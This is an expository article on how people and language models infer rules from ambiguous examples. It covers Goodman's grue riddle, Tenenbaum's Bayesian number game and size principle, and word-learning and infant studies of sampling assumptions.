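# How people and language models infer a rule from ambiguous examples

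## Why a few examples never settle the rule

Concept learning means inferring from a limited number of examples which things belong to a category. Children do it when they learn what the word "dog" covers, and adults do it when a colleague shows them two finished forms and asks for more of the same. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can do something similar, and researchers have begun to give people and models the same tasks and compare their answers. The tasks are difficult for both because a few examples always fit more than one rule.

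Suppose the sentence "The duck is in the canyon" is labelled X. The label could equally mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor location. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built six sorting tasks from sentences like this one. Each sentence has two features that could account for its label, and the person or model has to work out which one does.

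More examples can rule out some rules, but others still fit. In an illustration from Tamkin and colleagues, "The hawk is in the canyon" is labeled X and "The director is in the museum" is labeled Y. The label X could mean that the subject is an animal or that the place is outdoors. The next sentence, "The hiker is in the meadow", is also labeled X. This eliminates the animal rule, because a hiker counts as a human here, but the outdoor rule still fits. So do other rules, such as writing X whenever the subject begins with the letter h, or writing Y for museums and X for everywhere else. Few people would think of the h rule, yet it fits all three sentences as well as the outdoor rule does. The two rules give different labels to "The duck is in the canyon", which is X under the outdoor rule and Y under the h rule.

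### How many rules fit the same examples

A concept, or rule, determines which items belong to a category, and its extension is the set of those items. Rules with different wordings can have the same extension. In these sentences every subject is either a human or an animal, so "mentions an animal" and "does not mention a human" pick out the same sentences. The two rules would differ only on a sentence about something else, such as a stone, which would fit the second rule but not the first.

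The templates for the duck sentence combine twenty subjects with twenty locations, which makes 400 sentences. After three are labelled, each of the other 397 could still be X or Y. That leaves 2^397 possible labellings, a 120-digit number, and all of them agree with the three examples. Each further label halves the number, and it reaches one only when all 400 sentences are labelled. When there are infinitely many items, as with whole numbers or sentences in general, no finite set of examples can narrow the possibilities to one. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks involve only two competing rules, whereas in general infinitely many tasks may fit the examples.

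No learner considers all of these rules. The set that a learner does consider is called the hypothesis space. If it held only the animal rule and the outdoor rule, the hiker in the meadow would settle which one is right, but that example would not be enough for a learner who also considered rules about spelling.

The same is true of number sequences. In *Closed Form, Recursion, and Mindreading*, the mathematician Harold Reiter describes a game in which he guesses the next terms of a friend's sequence, which starts 1, 2, 4, 8. He correctly guesses 16, then incorrectly guesses 32. The sequence actually continues with 31 and 57.

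The friend has a valid rule, which gives the largest number of regions you can make inside a circle by marking n points on it and joining every pair with a straight line. That number is 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k points out of n. For one to five points the formula gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. For six points it gives 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

31 and 32 are not the only candidates for the sixth term. The product (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) is zero for each of the first five terms and 120 for the sixth, so adding a multiple of it to the circle formula leaves the first five terms unchanged and can make the sixth any number. With a multiplier of 69/120, the sequence runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 100. That rule is contrived, but mathematicians fairly often meet uncontrived problems, like the circle one, whose first few terms are misleading. According to MathWorld's *Strong Law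 of Small Numbers*, Richard Guy published 35 examples of deceptive appearances among small numbers in 1988, including the circle, and 40 more in 1990.

A learner who picks doubling because it is the simplest rule needs a way to decide what "simplest" means. Reiter raises this problem when considering simplicity as a remedy, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman had already shown how hard it is.

### Goodman's riddle

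Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983; first published in 1955). Given some future moment t, a thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for every emerald not examined before t.

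The worry that a pattern can continue in several ways long predates Goodman. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, traces it to David Hume, who observed in 1748 that bread may stop nourishing us however long it has done so, and to W. S. Jevons, who in 1874 gave examples of number patterns that hold for a while and then break. On Norton's account, Goodman added a symmetry between grue and green, which he used to answer the objection that grue is a bogus property because its definition mentions a date and green's does not. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours and means blue for things examined before t and green for the rest. A speaker who started with grue and bleen could define green as "grue before t and bleen otherwise", so in that speaker's language green would be the word with a date in its definition. Whether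 a rule looks simple therefore depends on the vocabulary, and examining more emeralds cannot settle which vocabulary to use.

Norton argues that the symmetry between green and grue holds only in contrived circumstances. Ordinarily, facts such as, presumably, what gives emeralds their colour separate the two, and an account of induction can use them. This makes the riddle much less mysterious, but it does not help a learner who has only the sample, because the facts that favour green come from outside it.

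Goodman's own answer also lies outside the sample. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman remarked. He pointed out to a lecture audience that every word they had heard so far came before the lecture's final sentence, yet nobody would conclude that every word still to come would do the same. For Goodman, linguistic practice, meaning how people have described the world and made predictions about it in the past, separates the patterns people extend from the ones they ignore. People have long predicted that things will be green, but they have no history of predicting that things will be grue.

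### What a learner adds to the examples

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the examples. Gordon and desJardins, who survey methods for choosing such biases in learning systems, start from Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. The word "bias" is not a criticism here. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, describe inductive biases as what allows learners to guess at all when the evidence is inconclusive. Of the 2^397 ways to finish the labelling, exactly half give the duck in the canyon an X and half give it a Y, so a learner that treated them all alike could do no better than chance, even after 399 labels.

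An inductive bias can exclude rules from the hypothesis space or rank the rules within it. Psychologists often model this ranking with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities. Logic alone can only exclude rules that conflict with an example, as the animal rule conflicts with the label on the hiker. It doesn't rank the rules that remain, so it gives no reason to call the letter-h rule a mistake.

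Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point with an imaginary pupil, whom Ginsborg (2020) discusses at length in *Wittgenstein on Going On*. The pupil has learned to write out series of numbers on command. Told "+2", the pupil continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers, "But I went on in the same way!"

Philosophers disagree about the point of the story. Saul Kripke and Crispin Wright read it as part of a challenge to the idea of following a rule, because a person's past behaviour fits any number of rules and looking into one's own mind does not narrow them down. John McDowell replies that people who take part in the practice of counting by twos can know which rule someone is following, and that the problem arises only for an observer trying to work it out from outside the practice. Ginsborg holds that the pupil makes a more primitive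 mistake by failing to continue in a way that fits what came before. In her view, children need this sense of how to go on before they can grasp a rule like "add two". On all these readings, the numbers up to 1000 do not by themselves logically exclude 1004.

Calling the pupil wrong therefore requires appealing to something besides the numbers on the page, often what the teacher meant. The intended rule is the one the task's designer had in mind, and an unintended rule is any other rule that fits all the examples. Choosing an unintended rule departs from what the designer wanted, but that alone does not make it a failure.

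### Ambiguous tasks and ambiguous inputs

Developers train a language model to predict text. This training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A model with only this training is called a base model. A post-trained model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has had further training to follow instructions, converse or reason. Either kind can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and every difficulty described so far applies to it.

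Tamkin and colleagues describe an employee who wants a model to write commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud service. The employee shows it two examples, which both happen to be for people with Japanese names and to place the storage in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards. The model might keep using Japan, or it might choose a region to match the name. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 sometimes did one and sometimes the other, and it chose a region outside Japan far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of a given national origin, showing that the name should not affect the region, made its commands nearly perfect for other names of that origin. The model is long out of date, but the two examples would be just as ambiguous for a newer one, and a user could easily overlook a changed region in a command with many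 parts.

This is task ambiguity, meaning that the instructions and examples fit more than one task. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish it from a clear task with an ambiguous input. Suppose the task is to say whom "her" refers to in "The nurse handed the doctor her phone". The sentence does not contain enough information to do it. In the example of the duck in the canyon, the ambiguity is in what to do with the sentence. A better instruction would remove that ambiguity, but it would not settle whose phone the nurse handed over.

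### Why people are the comparison

Because examples do not settle the rule, whoever writes them relies on readers to infer the intended one. Reiter describes a mathematics contest whose draft gave the sequence 2, 4, 8, 14, 22 and asked for the sum of the next two terms. The editor suggested defining the sequence. The author saw no need, because all good students would notice that the differences between terms (2, 4, 6, 8) rise steadily, so the next terms were obviously 32 and 44. The author's confidence came from a belief about how other people read the five numbers, rather than from the numbers themselves. Reiter thinks such sequences belong in the classroom but not in contests.

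People who write prompts rely on the same belief, and it may be false for a language model. Suppose a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep". Is a yellow cube a dax or a fep? Many studies have found that people tend to go by shape from a very young age. Allen and colleagues put questions of this kind to three vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models also favoured shape overall, but how strongly they did so depended on whether the objects were shown as pictures or described in words and, in the descriptions, on whether the shape or the colour came first. Allen and colleagues did not run the same tasks with people, so their results do not show whether people's answers would vary in the same way.

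Language models may tend to infer the same rules as people, because they learn from text that people wrote. If Goodman was right that habits of description decide which patterns people extend, that text should reflect a good deal of human inductive bias. A model might acquire this bias along with the language, though experiments are needed to test whether it does.

People's guesses show what the writer of an example can expect from a reader, but they don't establish which rule is correct. Reiter guessed 32 and was wrong, as most readers probably would be. It is therefore useful to know whether language models, given the same ambiguous examples, choose the same rules as people and go wrong on the same items. A model that shared people's preferences would be easier to instruct by example, though it would also make the same mistakes. A model with different preferences could follow an unintended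 rule unnoticed until someone gave it an item for which that rule and the intended one produce different answers.

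## The number game and the Bayesian account of concept learning

The number game is a simple way to see which rules people prefer when several fit the examples. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced it in his MIT doctoral thesis, *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning* (1999), along with a mathematical model of how people play it. A player sees one or more numbers that belong to an unknown concept and judges which other numbers belong to it too. Numbers suit this purpose because adults know many rules about them and a researcher can list exactly which numbers each rule covers, which would be impossible for a concept like "dog".

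### What people saw and how they answered

Participants read about short computer programs that each use one simple concept to accept some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and reject the rest. The instructions gave four example concepts: even numbers, numbers between 30 and 45, powers of 3, and numbers below 10. Two are mathematical properties and two are ranges, to avoid biasing people towards either kind.

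On each trial, participants saw one or four numbers, described as random examples of what a program accepts. They then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers, on a scale from 1 (below 5%) through 4 (50%) to 7 (more than 95%). They never saw a number that a program had rejected.

Eight people from around MIT each completed eight trials. The first two trials showed a single example, 16 or 60. The other six showed four examples each, and Tenenbaum designed them in pairs that shared a number: 16, 8, 2, 64 with 16, 23, 19, 20; 60, 80, 10, 30 with 60, 52, 57, 55; and 81, 25, 4, 36 with 81, 98, 86, 93. In each pair, the first set fits a simple mathematical rule, and the second contains numbers of similar size that follow no obvious rule.

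After one example, people were unsure and gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slight preferences. Tenenbaum reports these ratings in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, a short later paper on the same experiment. Given 16, people rated 8 above both 9 and 6, and 17 above 87. Given 60, they rated 50 above 51 and 63 above 43. They slightly favored numbers that shared arithmetical properties with the example or were close to it.

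Four examples changed the answers a great deal. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated powers of two as close to certain to fit the rule and nearly all other numbers as close to impossible. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same for multiples of ten, although those examples are also all even and all multiples of five.

The sets without a mathematical rule produced a gradient instead. After participants saw 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings declined with distance from the examples. Ratings dropped below the halfway mark for numbers more than about two or three beyond the smallest or largest example, a distance roughly equal to the typical gap between neighbouring examples. All participants produced roughly the same gradient, although they could have generalized more widely or found a complicated rule that covers those four numbers.

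### How the model works

Tenenbaum's model computes the probability that a number belongs to the concept, given the examples. It starts from a hypothesis space, which in the later paper contains 5,083 rules. Intervals account for 5,050 of them, one for every run of consecutive numbers from 1 to 100. The other 33 are mathematical: odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers that end in the same digit. The model represents each rule only by its extension, the set of numbers it covers.

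Each rule h has a prior, p(h), which is its plausibility before any examples are seen. Tenenbaum gave half of the total probability to the mathematical rules and divided it equally among them. He divided the other half among the intervals according to their length. An interval that covers |h| numbers gets a prior proportional to |h| × e^(−|h|/10), which is highest for intervals of ten numbers. Because there are far more intervals than mathematical rules, the average interval has only about 1/150 of the prior of a mathematical rule.

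The likelihood, p(X | h), is the probability of seeing the examples X if h is the true rule. Here the model assumes strong sampling, meaning that the computer picks each example at random from the numbers that the rule covers, though people may not always assume this. If a rule covers |h| numbers, each of them has a chance of 1/|h| of coming up. Assuming that the same number can come up more than once, n examples together have the likelihood

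p(X | h) = 1/|h|^n if h covers all the examples, and 0 if it does not.

When two rules both fit the examples, the one that covers fewer numbers therefore has a higher likelihood, and its advantage grows with every example. Tenenbaum named this the size principle.

Bayes' rule combines the two quantities into a posterior, the plausibility of the rule after the examples:

p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′).

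The sum below the line runs over every rule h′ in the hypothesis space and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

To estimate the probability that a new number y belongs to the concept, the model uses hypothesis averaging, which sums the posteriors of all the rules that cover y instead of choosing a single rule. If those posteriors sum to 0.3, y belongs with probability 0.3.

### A worked example with four rules

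Suppose a learner considers only four rules, all equally plausible at the start. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers, 25 multiples of 4, 10 squares and 7 powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). The first example, 16, fits all four rules. Its likelihood is 1/50 under the even rule, 1/25 under multiples of 4, 1/10 under squares and 1/7 under powers of two. Dividing each likelihood by their sum, about 0.303, gives the posteriors. The table shows the calculation as the other examples arrive.

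| Rule | Numbers covered | After 16 | After 16, 8 | After 16, 8, 2 | After 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Multiples of 4 | 25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Squares | 10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Powers of two | 7 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.997 | 0.9996 |

After 16 alone, every rule has a probability below one half. The number 10 is even but fits none of the other rules, so it belongs with probability 0.07. The probability is 0.20 for 20, which is also a multiple of 4, and it rises to 0.33 for 9, 0.53 for 36 and 0.67 for 32. The numbers 4 and 64 are certain to belong because they fit all four rules. These graded answers resemble judgements of similarity to 16, although the learner has only added up the probabilities of the rules that each number fits.

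The second example, 8, rules out the squares, and the third, 2, rules out the multiples of 4. The even rule still fits after all four examples, but its likelihood is 1/50^4, against 1/7^4 for powers of two. The odds against it are (50/7)^4, or about 2,600 to 1, and the probability for 10 has dropped to 0.0004. Tenenbaum's thesis gives odds of almost 5,000 to 1 for the same comparison because it leaves out 1 and so counts only six powers of two.

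The answers after one example depend heavily on which rules the learner considers. The Gureckis Lab's interactive teaching version of the game has a fuller hypothesis space that includes powers of 4. After 16, that rule has a posterior of 0.33, compared with 0.16 for powers of two and 0.10 for squares. By the fourth example, the fuller hypothesis space no longer changes the answer, because the examples include 8 and 2, which are not powers of 4. A learner who initially preferred even numbers would also favor powers of two by then, unless the initial preference was stronger than about 2,600 to 1.

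### Why the likelihood needs a prior

Likelihood alone would favor strange rules. The rule "powers of two except 32" fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 and covers six numbers instead of seven, so its likelihood is 1/6^4, about 1.85 times that of "powers of two". Under the ordinary rule, it is a small coincidence that 32 has not come up yet, while the odd rule guarantees its absence.

The rule "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" has an even higher likelihood, 1/4^4, which is more than nine times that of powers of two. No rule that fits the examples can have a higher likelihood, because none can cover fewer numbers. If every set of numbers had the same prior, a learner who chose the single most likely rule would always choose the list of examples and never extend the concept to anything new.

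People do not answer this way, and the model avoids it by giving such rules a very low prior or by leaving them out of the hypothesis space, which amounts to a prior of zero. Suppose "powers of two except 32" has a prior a thousand times lower than "powers of two". After the four examples, the ordinary rule is still about 540 times more probable. Further examples could reverse this. Tenenbaum imagines fifteen random examples, all of them powers of two, in which 32 never appears. The likelihood then favours the rule that excludes 32 by about 10 to 1. With the thousandfold lower prior, it would take 45 examples without a 32 for that rule to become the more probable one, and a learner who had left it out of the hypothesis space could never infer it.

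The odd rule resembles Goodman's "grue". In a Bayesian model, people's preference for "green" goes into the prior, whatever its origin.

People can also apply different priors to the same numbers in different settings. Tenenbaum gives the example of 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If these are healthy cholesterol levels on some scale, 1183 is probably healthy too and 400 probably is not. If a computer program accepts them in a version of the number game, 400 becomes much more likely and 1183 much less likely. People expect healthy blood levels to form a continuous range, but when they think about arithmetic they notice that all four numbers are multiples of 100.

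### Rules and similarity from one calculation

Many psychologists had explained such results with two mental processes, one that applies rules and another that compares new items with remembered examples. Tenenbaum argued that a single calculation could produce both patterns, depending on how the posterior is spread over the rules.

When the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the powers of two cover far fewer numbers than the rival rules do. The shortest interval containing all four examples, 2 to 64, covers 63 numbers, nine times as many as the powers of two. Over four examples, this gives the powers of two a likelihood advantage over that interval of 9^4, or 6,561 to 1. Nearly all the probability goes to the powers of two, so predictions about a new number depend almost entirely on whether it is one.

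When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, none of the mathematical rules fits, but many similar intervals do. The shortest, 16 to 23, covers eight numbers. The interval from 15 to 24 covers ten, and its likelihood is lower by a factor of only about 2.4. The posterior is therefore spread over many overlapping intervals. Fewer of them include numbers farther from the examples, so the probability declines gradually. With Tenenbaum's prior, hypothesis averaging gives probabilities of about 0.72 for 24, 0.53 for 25 and 0.39 for 26. The probability falls below one half at a distance of three from the nearest example, much as people's ratings did.

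To check that the model needed both the size principle and hypothesis averaging, Tenenbaum removed each in turn. The version without the size principle weights each fitting rule by its prior alone. In the four-rule example, it would give 10 a probability of one half after 16, 8, 2 and 64, and another hundred powers of two would not change that. The version without averaging always uses only the smallest fitting rule, even after a single example. The full model matched people's average ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. The version without the size principle reached 0.74, failing mainly on the trials with four examples, and the version without averaging reached 0.47.

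The averaging idea comes from Roger Shepard's work on generalization, or how readily a person or animal extends what it has learned about one item to another. Psychologists can use data on how similar people find items to build a map on which similar items lie close together. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) summarizes Shepard's law, published in 1987, as a close to exponential decline in generalization with distance on such a map. Generalization drops steeply at first and then more slowly, roughly as e^(−kd), where d is distance and k is a constant.

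Shepard derived this curve by assuming the learner knows that the example lies in some region of items that share its consequence, such as being good to eat, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. Most of the regions that could contain the example also contain a nearby item, but only a few contain a distant one, so adding up the regions produces the curve. Shepard and Kannappan note that as the learner finds out which other items share the consequence, the curve should move towards the actual probabilities.

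Tenenbaum kept this idea but added the size principle, which weights rules by size and makes generalization sharpen as examples accumulate. Without it, his model is essentially Shepard's approach, which does well with one example because a single example gives small rules only a modest advantage. He also let the candidates be any sets of items instead of connected regions. The powers of two are scattered along the number line, so closeness to 16 can't explain why people accept 64 and reject 17.

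People almost certainly do not work through thousands of rules in their heads. When Tenenbaum asked participants afterwards how they had decided, they typically said that a mathematical rule had "popped out" at them or, if none had, that they had gone by how close the numbers were. He presents the model as an account of what a learner with certain knowledge should conclude from the examples, and argues that these shortcuts come close to it in the situations where people use them. The model can therefore match people's ratings even if they reach them by a very different process.

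### A larger dataset

Tenenbaum's experiment, with eight participants and eight trials, is a small basis for a theory of concept learning. *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (Bigelow and Piantadosi, 2016) reports results from 606 participants and 255 sets of examples. Participants saw a set such as {16, 12} and judged which other numbers were likely to belong to it, choosing between two answers for each number instead of giving a rating. The dataset contains 272,700 choices, or 450 per participant. As in Tenenbaum's results, participants sometimes generalized by rules such as "even numbers" or "powers of two" and sometimes by distance, as in "numbers near 50".

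The change from ratings to two-way choices means that researchers know only what share of people said yes, not how confident each person was. If 60% accept a number, each participant may have been mildly inclined to accept it, or 60% may have settled firmly on one rule and the rest on another. Tenenbaum's smaller experiment helps here because most individual participants' ratings looked like noisier versions of the average, so the gradients were not just a mixture of people with sharp but different rules.

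The shares are also less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. If the choices were spread evenly over 255 sets and 100 numbers, there would be about 11 for each combination of set and number. A share near 50% would then have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The pattern over a whole set is much more reliable than the share for any single number.

### Did Tenenbaum choose the priors to fit the answers?

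Researchers who build a Bayesian model choose its hypothesis space and priors. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that, with enough freedom in both, the model could match almost any answers without explaining them.

Tenenbaum based the hypothesis space for the number game on an earlier study, rather than on people's answers in the game itself. In that study, people judged how similar the numbers from 0 to 9 are to one another. A statistical method for finding overlapping groups had produced eight groups that accounted for about 91% of the variation in those judgements. Some were mathematical, such as {2, 4, 8} and {3, 6, 9}, and others were runs of consecutive numbers, such as {1, 2, 3, 4} and {6, 7, 8, 9}. The hypothesis space for the number game has the same two kinds of rules. Collecting similarity judgements for all 4,950 pairs of numbers up to 100 was impractical, so Tenenbaum wrote the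 larger space by hand, and he concedes that the particular choices were arbitrary.

In a related experiment on learning new words, participants saw photographs of objects with a made-up name. He built the hypothesis space from their judgements of how similar the objects were, adding a preference for everyday categories such as dogs. The model's R² on that task was 0.98. This fit is stronger evidence than the number game provides, because the similarity judgements fixed most of the hypothesis space before the model made any predictions.

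The number game model also has two adjustable settings: the share of the prior given to mathematical rules and the typical length of an interval. In the thesis, Tenenbaum set them by intuition at two thirds and ten before running the experiment, and did not adjust them afterwards. The later paper treats both as free parameters and uses one half for the share. This change in the share has little effect on the clearest results. Only intervals fit 16, 23, 19 and 20, so the share cancels out, and after 16, 8, 2 and 64 the likelihood outweighs the change. Predictions from a single example are more sensitive to the share.

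Priors alone also cannot explain why people were more confident in powers of two after four examples than after one. Even numbers and powers of two both fit the first example, 16, and both still fit after 8, 2 and 64. The same prior has to account for people's answers in both cases, so without the size principle, a prior that favoured powers of two strongly enough to explain their confidence after four examples would make them just as confident after one.

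The sceptic has a better case where the model fitted badly. After people saw 60, 52, 57 and 55, their ratings changed abruptly around 50 and 60, and after 81, 98, 86 and 93 they did so around 70. The model predicted smooth curves. Tenenbaum suggests giving a higher prior to intervals that begin or end at a multiple of ten. This is plausible and agrees with how participants described the concepts in words, but he proposed it after seeing the ratings, so it would need a test on new examples. The Bigelow and Piantadosi dataset is large enough for one, because a researcher can estimate the priors from some of its 255 sets and predict the answers to the others.

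Tenenbaum says he has no simple answer to where priors come from. People bring different knowledge to different subjects, and he regards it as a strength that the theory can accommodate all of it. He thinks a theory of concept learning should explain how people use that knowledge to generalize, and that explaining where the knowledge comes from is a separate task. He suggests that it probably comes from noticing which things cluster together and from having theories about how a subject works. This answer accepts part of the objection. The model shows how someone who already finds "powers of two" a natural idea can become confident of it after four numbers, but it does not explain why they find it more natural than "powers of two except 32".

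## The size principle and what people assume about how examples were chosen

In Tenenbaum's model, the learner has a prior and also assumes strong sampling, meaning that the examples come at random from within the concept. Participants in the number game learned this from the instructions, but people seldom get such assurances outside a laboratory. A learner who makes a different assumption about sampling should draw a different conclusion from the same numbers.

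### Strong and weak sampling

Strong sampling is what produces the size principle. Written as the odds between two rules, h₁ and h₂, that both fit n examples, the principle is

p(h₁ | X) / p(h₂ | X) = (|h₂| / |h₁|)^n × p(h₁) / p(h₂).

Every example that fits both rules therefore multiplies the odds in favour of powers of two over even numbers by 50/7, or about seven.

Under weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the concept and then learns whether they belong to it. Suppose a player picks numbers from 1 to 100 at random and asks the program about each one. The chance of picking 16 is 1/100 whatever the rule is, and the answer is certain to be yes under every rule that covers 16. After n accepted numbers, every rule that covers them all has a likelihood of 1/100^n. This factor cancels out in Bayes' rule, so the examples can eliminate rules that don't fit, but the relative odds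 of the remaining rules are the same as in the prior.

In the earlier example with four equally plausible rules (even numbers, multiples of 4, squares and powers of two), the number 10 fits only the even rule. Under weak sampling, the probability that 10 belongs is 0.25 after 16, which fits all four rules. The next example, 8, eliminates the squares and raises the probability to 0.33. Then 2 eliminates the multiples of 4 and raises it to 0.5, where it stays after 64. Under strong sampling, the same four numbers instead lowered the probability from 0.07 after 16 to 0.0004 after 64.

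If the player picked the four numbers at random without knowing the rule, it is a coincidence that they are all powers of two. That coincidence is equally large whether the rule is even numbers or powers of two, so it isn't evidence for either. Under strong sampling, it would be a coincidence only if the true rule were the broader one, even numbers. Psychologists call this a suspicious coincidence. A learner who assumes weak sampling can still infer powers of two, but only with the help of rejected numbers. For example, if the program rejects 10, the rule can't be even numbers.

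### One Dalmatian or three

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) tested whether people notice suspicious coincidences when they learn a new word. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" cannot tell whether the word means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. As Jenkins and colleagues (2015) point out, no number of Dalmatian examples could rule out the broader meanings, because the other dogs might not have come up yet. A learner who only rules out meanings that don't fit the examples should give the same answers after three Dalmatians as after one, whereas the size principle predicts a shift towards "Dalmatian".

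Twenty-two students from MIT and Stanford played a game in which they helped Mr. Frog, a puppet who spoke a different language. They saw photographs of one or three objects with a made-up name, then looked through a set of 24 and picked out the others that Mr. Frog would call by that name. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles, and the percentages below are averages over all three.

After seeing one Dalmatian, the students picked 96% of the other Dalmatians, 76% of the other dogs and 9% of the other animals. After seeing three Dalmatians, they still picked nearly all the other Dalmatians but only 16% of the other dogs. After seeing three different kinds of dog, they picked 91% of the other dogs, and after three different animals, 87% of the other animals. People generally extended the word to the narrowest familiar category that contained all the examples.

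Xu and Tenenbaum also ran two experiments with three- and four-year-olds, using toys instead of photographs. The table shows how often each group extended the word to the everyday category, such as other breeds of dog.

| Group | After one example | After three of the same narrow kind | After three kinds from the everyday category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 adults, picking photographs | 76% | 16% | 91% |
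| 36 children, picking toys | 31% | 13% | 47% |
| 36 other children, answering yes or no about each toy | 40% | 6% | 75% |

The second experiment with children also tested a simpler explanation. A child who sees three objects usually hears the new word three times, which might strengthen the word's link to the features those objects share. The experimenter named the single object three times and each of the three objects once, so children heard the word equally often in both conditions. They still extended it more narrowly after three objects, so they seem to have kept track of the number of different examples.

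After one example, adults extended the word to the everyday category about twice as often as children did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that new words usually name categories at this level. In the model, this is a difference in the prior, and the likelihood then shifts both groups' judgments in the same direction.

The adults' shift was large, though smaller than a literal use of the size principle would produce. If we read the percentages as probabilities, the odds of the broader meaning fell from about 3 to 1 in favour to about 5 to 1 against, a factor of roughly 17. Two additional examples would produce that factor if dogs were about four times as numerous as Dalmatians, but the real ratio is much higher. People may judge a category's size by something other than the number of members, for example how varied they look, or they may treat three similar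 Dalmatians as fewer than three independent pieces of evidence.

### Who picked the examples

Three examples should narrow the meaning less if nobody picked them for being feps. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with 14 adults and 24 children in a companion study, also published in 2007. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word pointed out three objects. In the other, the learner saw one labelled object, picked two more and heard that both were right. In both conditions, the three examples were of the same narrow kind. The teacher could pick from within the concept, but the learners were guessing, so their choices came closer to weak sampling. As predicted, people extended the word more narrowly when the teacher had picked the examples.

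This is one of the most direct tests of the idea, but it was a small study. Among the adults, the conditions differed by 1.49 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 2.97, so the true effect could have been negligible or very large.

*Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) reports five replications, four online and one in person. All five found a difference in the predicted direction, but in the first three it was small enough to be due to chance, with d between 0.17 and 0.45. The last two used objects that varied less within each narrow kind, as the original objects did, and the difference became clear. The largest replication, with 347 people after exclusions and a preregistered sample size, gave a d of 0.71. Pooling all five with the two original results gives a d of 0.53, about a third of the original estimate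 for adults.

Lewis and Frank excluded learners who picked objects of another kind, because those learners ended up with different examples. If anything, this probably made the effect look smaller, since they were presumably the learners most inclined to think the word had a broad meaning, and there was no matching exclusion in the teacher condition.

Other experiments also found that people's inferences depend on how the examples were chosen. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, studied judgements about which things share a property. People followed the size principle more often when Fernbach made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but not consistently. A later paper, *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, found that assumptions about sampling strongly affect how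 people generalize from varied examples, which usually support broader conclusions than similar ones do.

That paper also notes that many experiments compare a helpful source with a random one, which differs slightly from comparing strong with weak sampling. A computer that draws numbers at random from within the rule is a strong sampler, but it isn't trying to help. A random draw of dogs could happen to produce three Dalmatians, but someone teaching the word "dog" would be unlikely to choose them, because they would suggest that the word means only Dalmatians. Three Dalmatians from a teacher are therefore stronger evidence for that narrower meaning than three from a random draw.

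### Infants

Children are sensitive to such coincidences before they can talk. Lewis and Frank cite as converging evidence a 2006 study by the psychologist LouAnn Gerken, in which nine-month-olds listened to three-syllable strings whose first syllable repeats. One group heard strings with varied endings, such as "leledi" and "wiwije". The other group heard only strings ending in "di", such as "leledi" and "wiwidi". The second group's strings fit both the broad pattern, in which any syllable can come last, and a narrower one, in which the last syllable is always "di".

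The infants who had heard varied endings recognized the broad pattern in strings made of entirely new syllables. Those who had heard only strings ending in "di" did not, but they extended the narrower pattern to new strings with that ending. If any syllable could come last, it would be a suspicious coincidence for every string to end in the same one.

Gerken varied the examples. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) also varied how an adult obtained them (*Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*). They tested 130 infants, averaging 15 months old, in groups of about 15 to 17. Each infant saw a box with a window that showed 16 balls, either 12 blue and 4 yellow or the reverse. An experimenter took out some blue balls, squeezed each one so that it squeaked, and then handed the infant a yellow ball that did not squeak. Infants who expected the yellow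 ball to squeak should squeeze it.

When the experimenter took three blue balls from the mostly blue box, 80% of the infants squeezed the yellow ball. When the same three balls came from the mostly yellow box, 33% did, and 38% did in a repetition. Drawing three blue balls in a row from a mostly yellow box is unlikely by chance, which suggests that the experimenter was choosing blue balls for a reason, perhaps because only those squeak.

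The number of balls also mattered. After the experimenter took one blue ball from the mostly yellow box, 82% of the infants squeezed the yellow one, and the figure was the same when the experimenter squeezed the blue ball six times. This rules out the explanation that infants lose interest in squeezing yellow balls simply because they have seen blue ones squeezed many times. After two blue balls, 47% squeezed the yellow one. That is between the results for one and three balls, as the size principle predicts, but the difference between two and three was not statistically significant.

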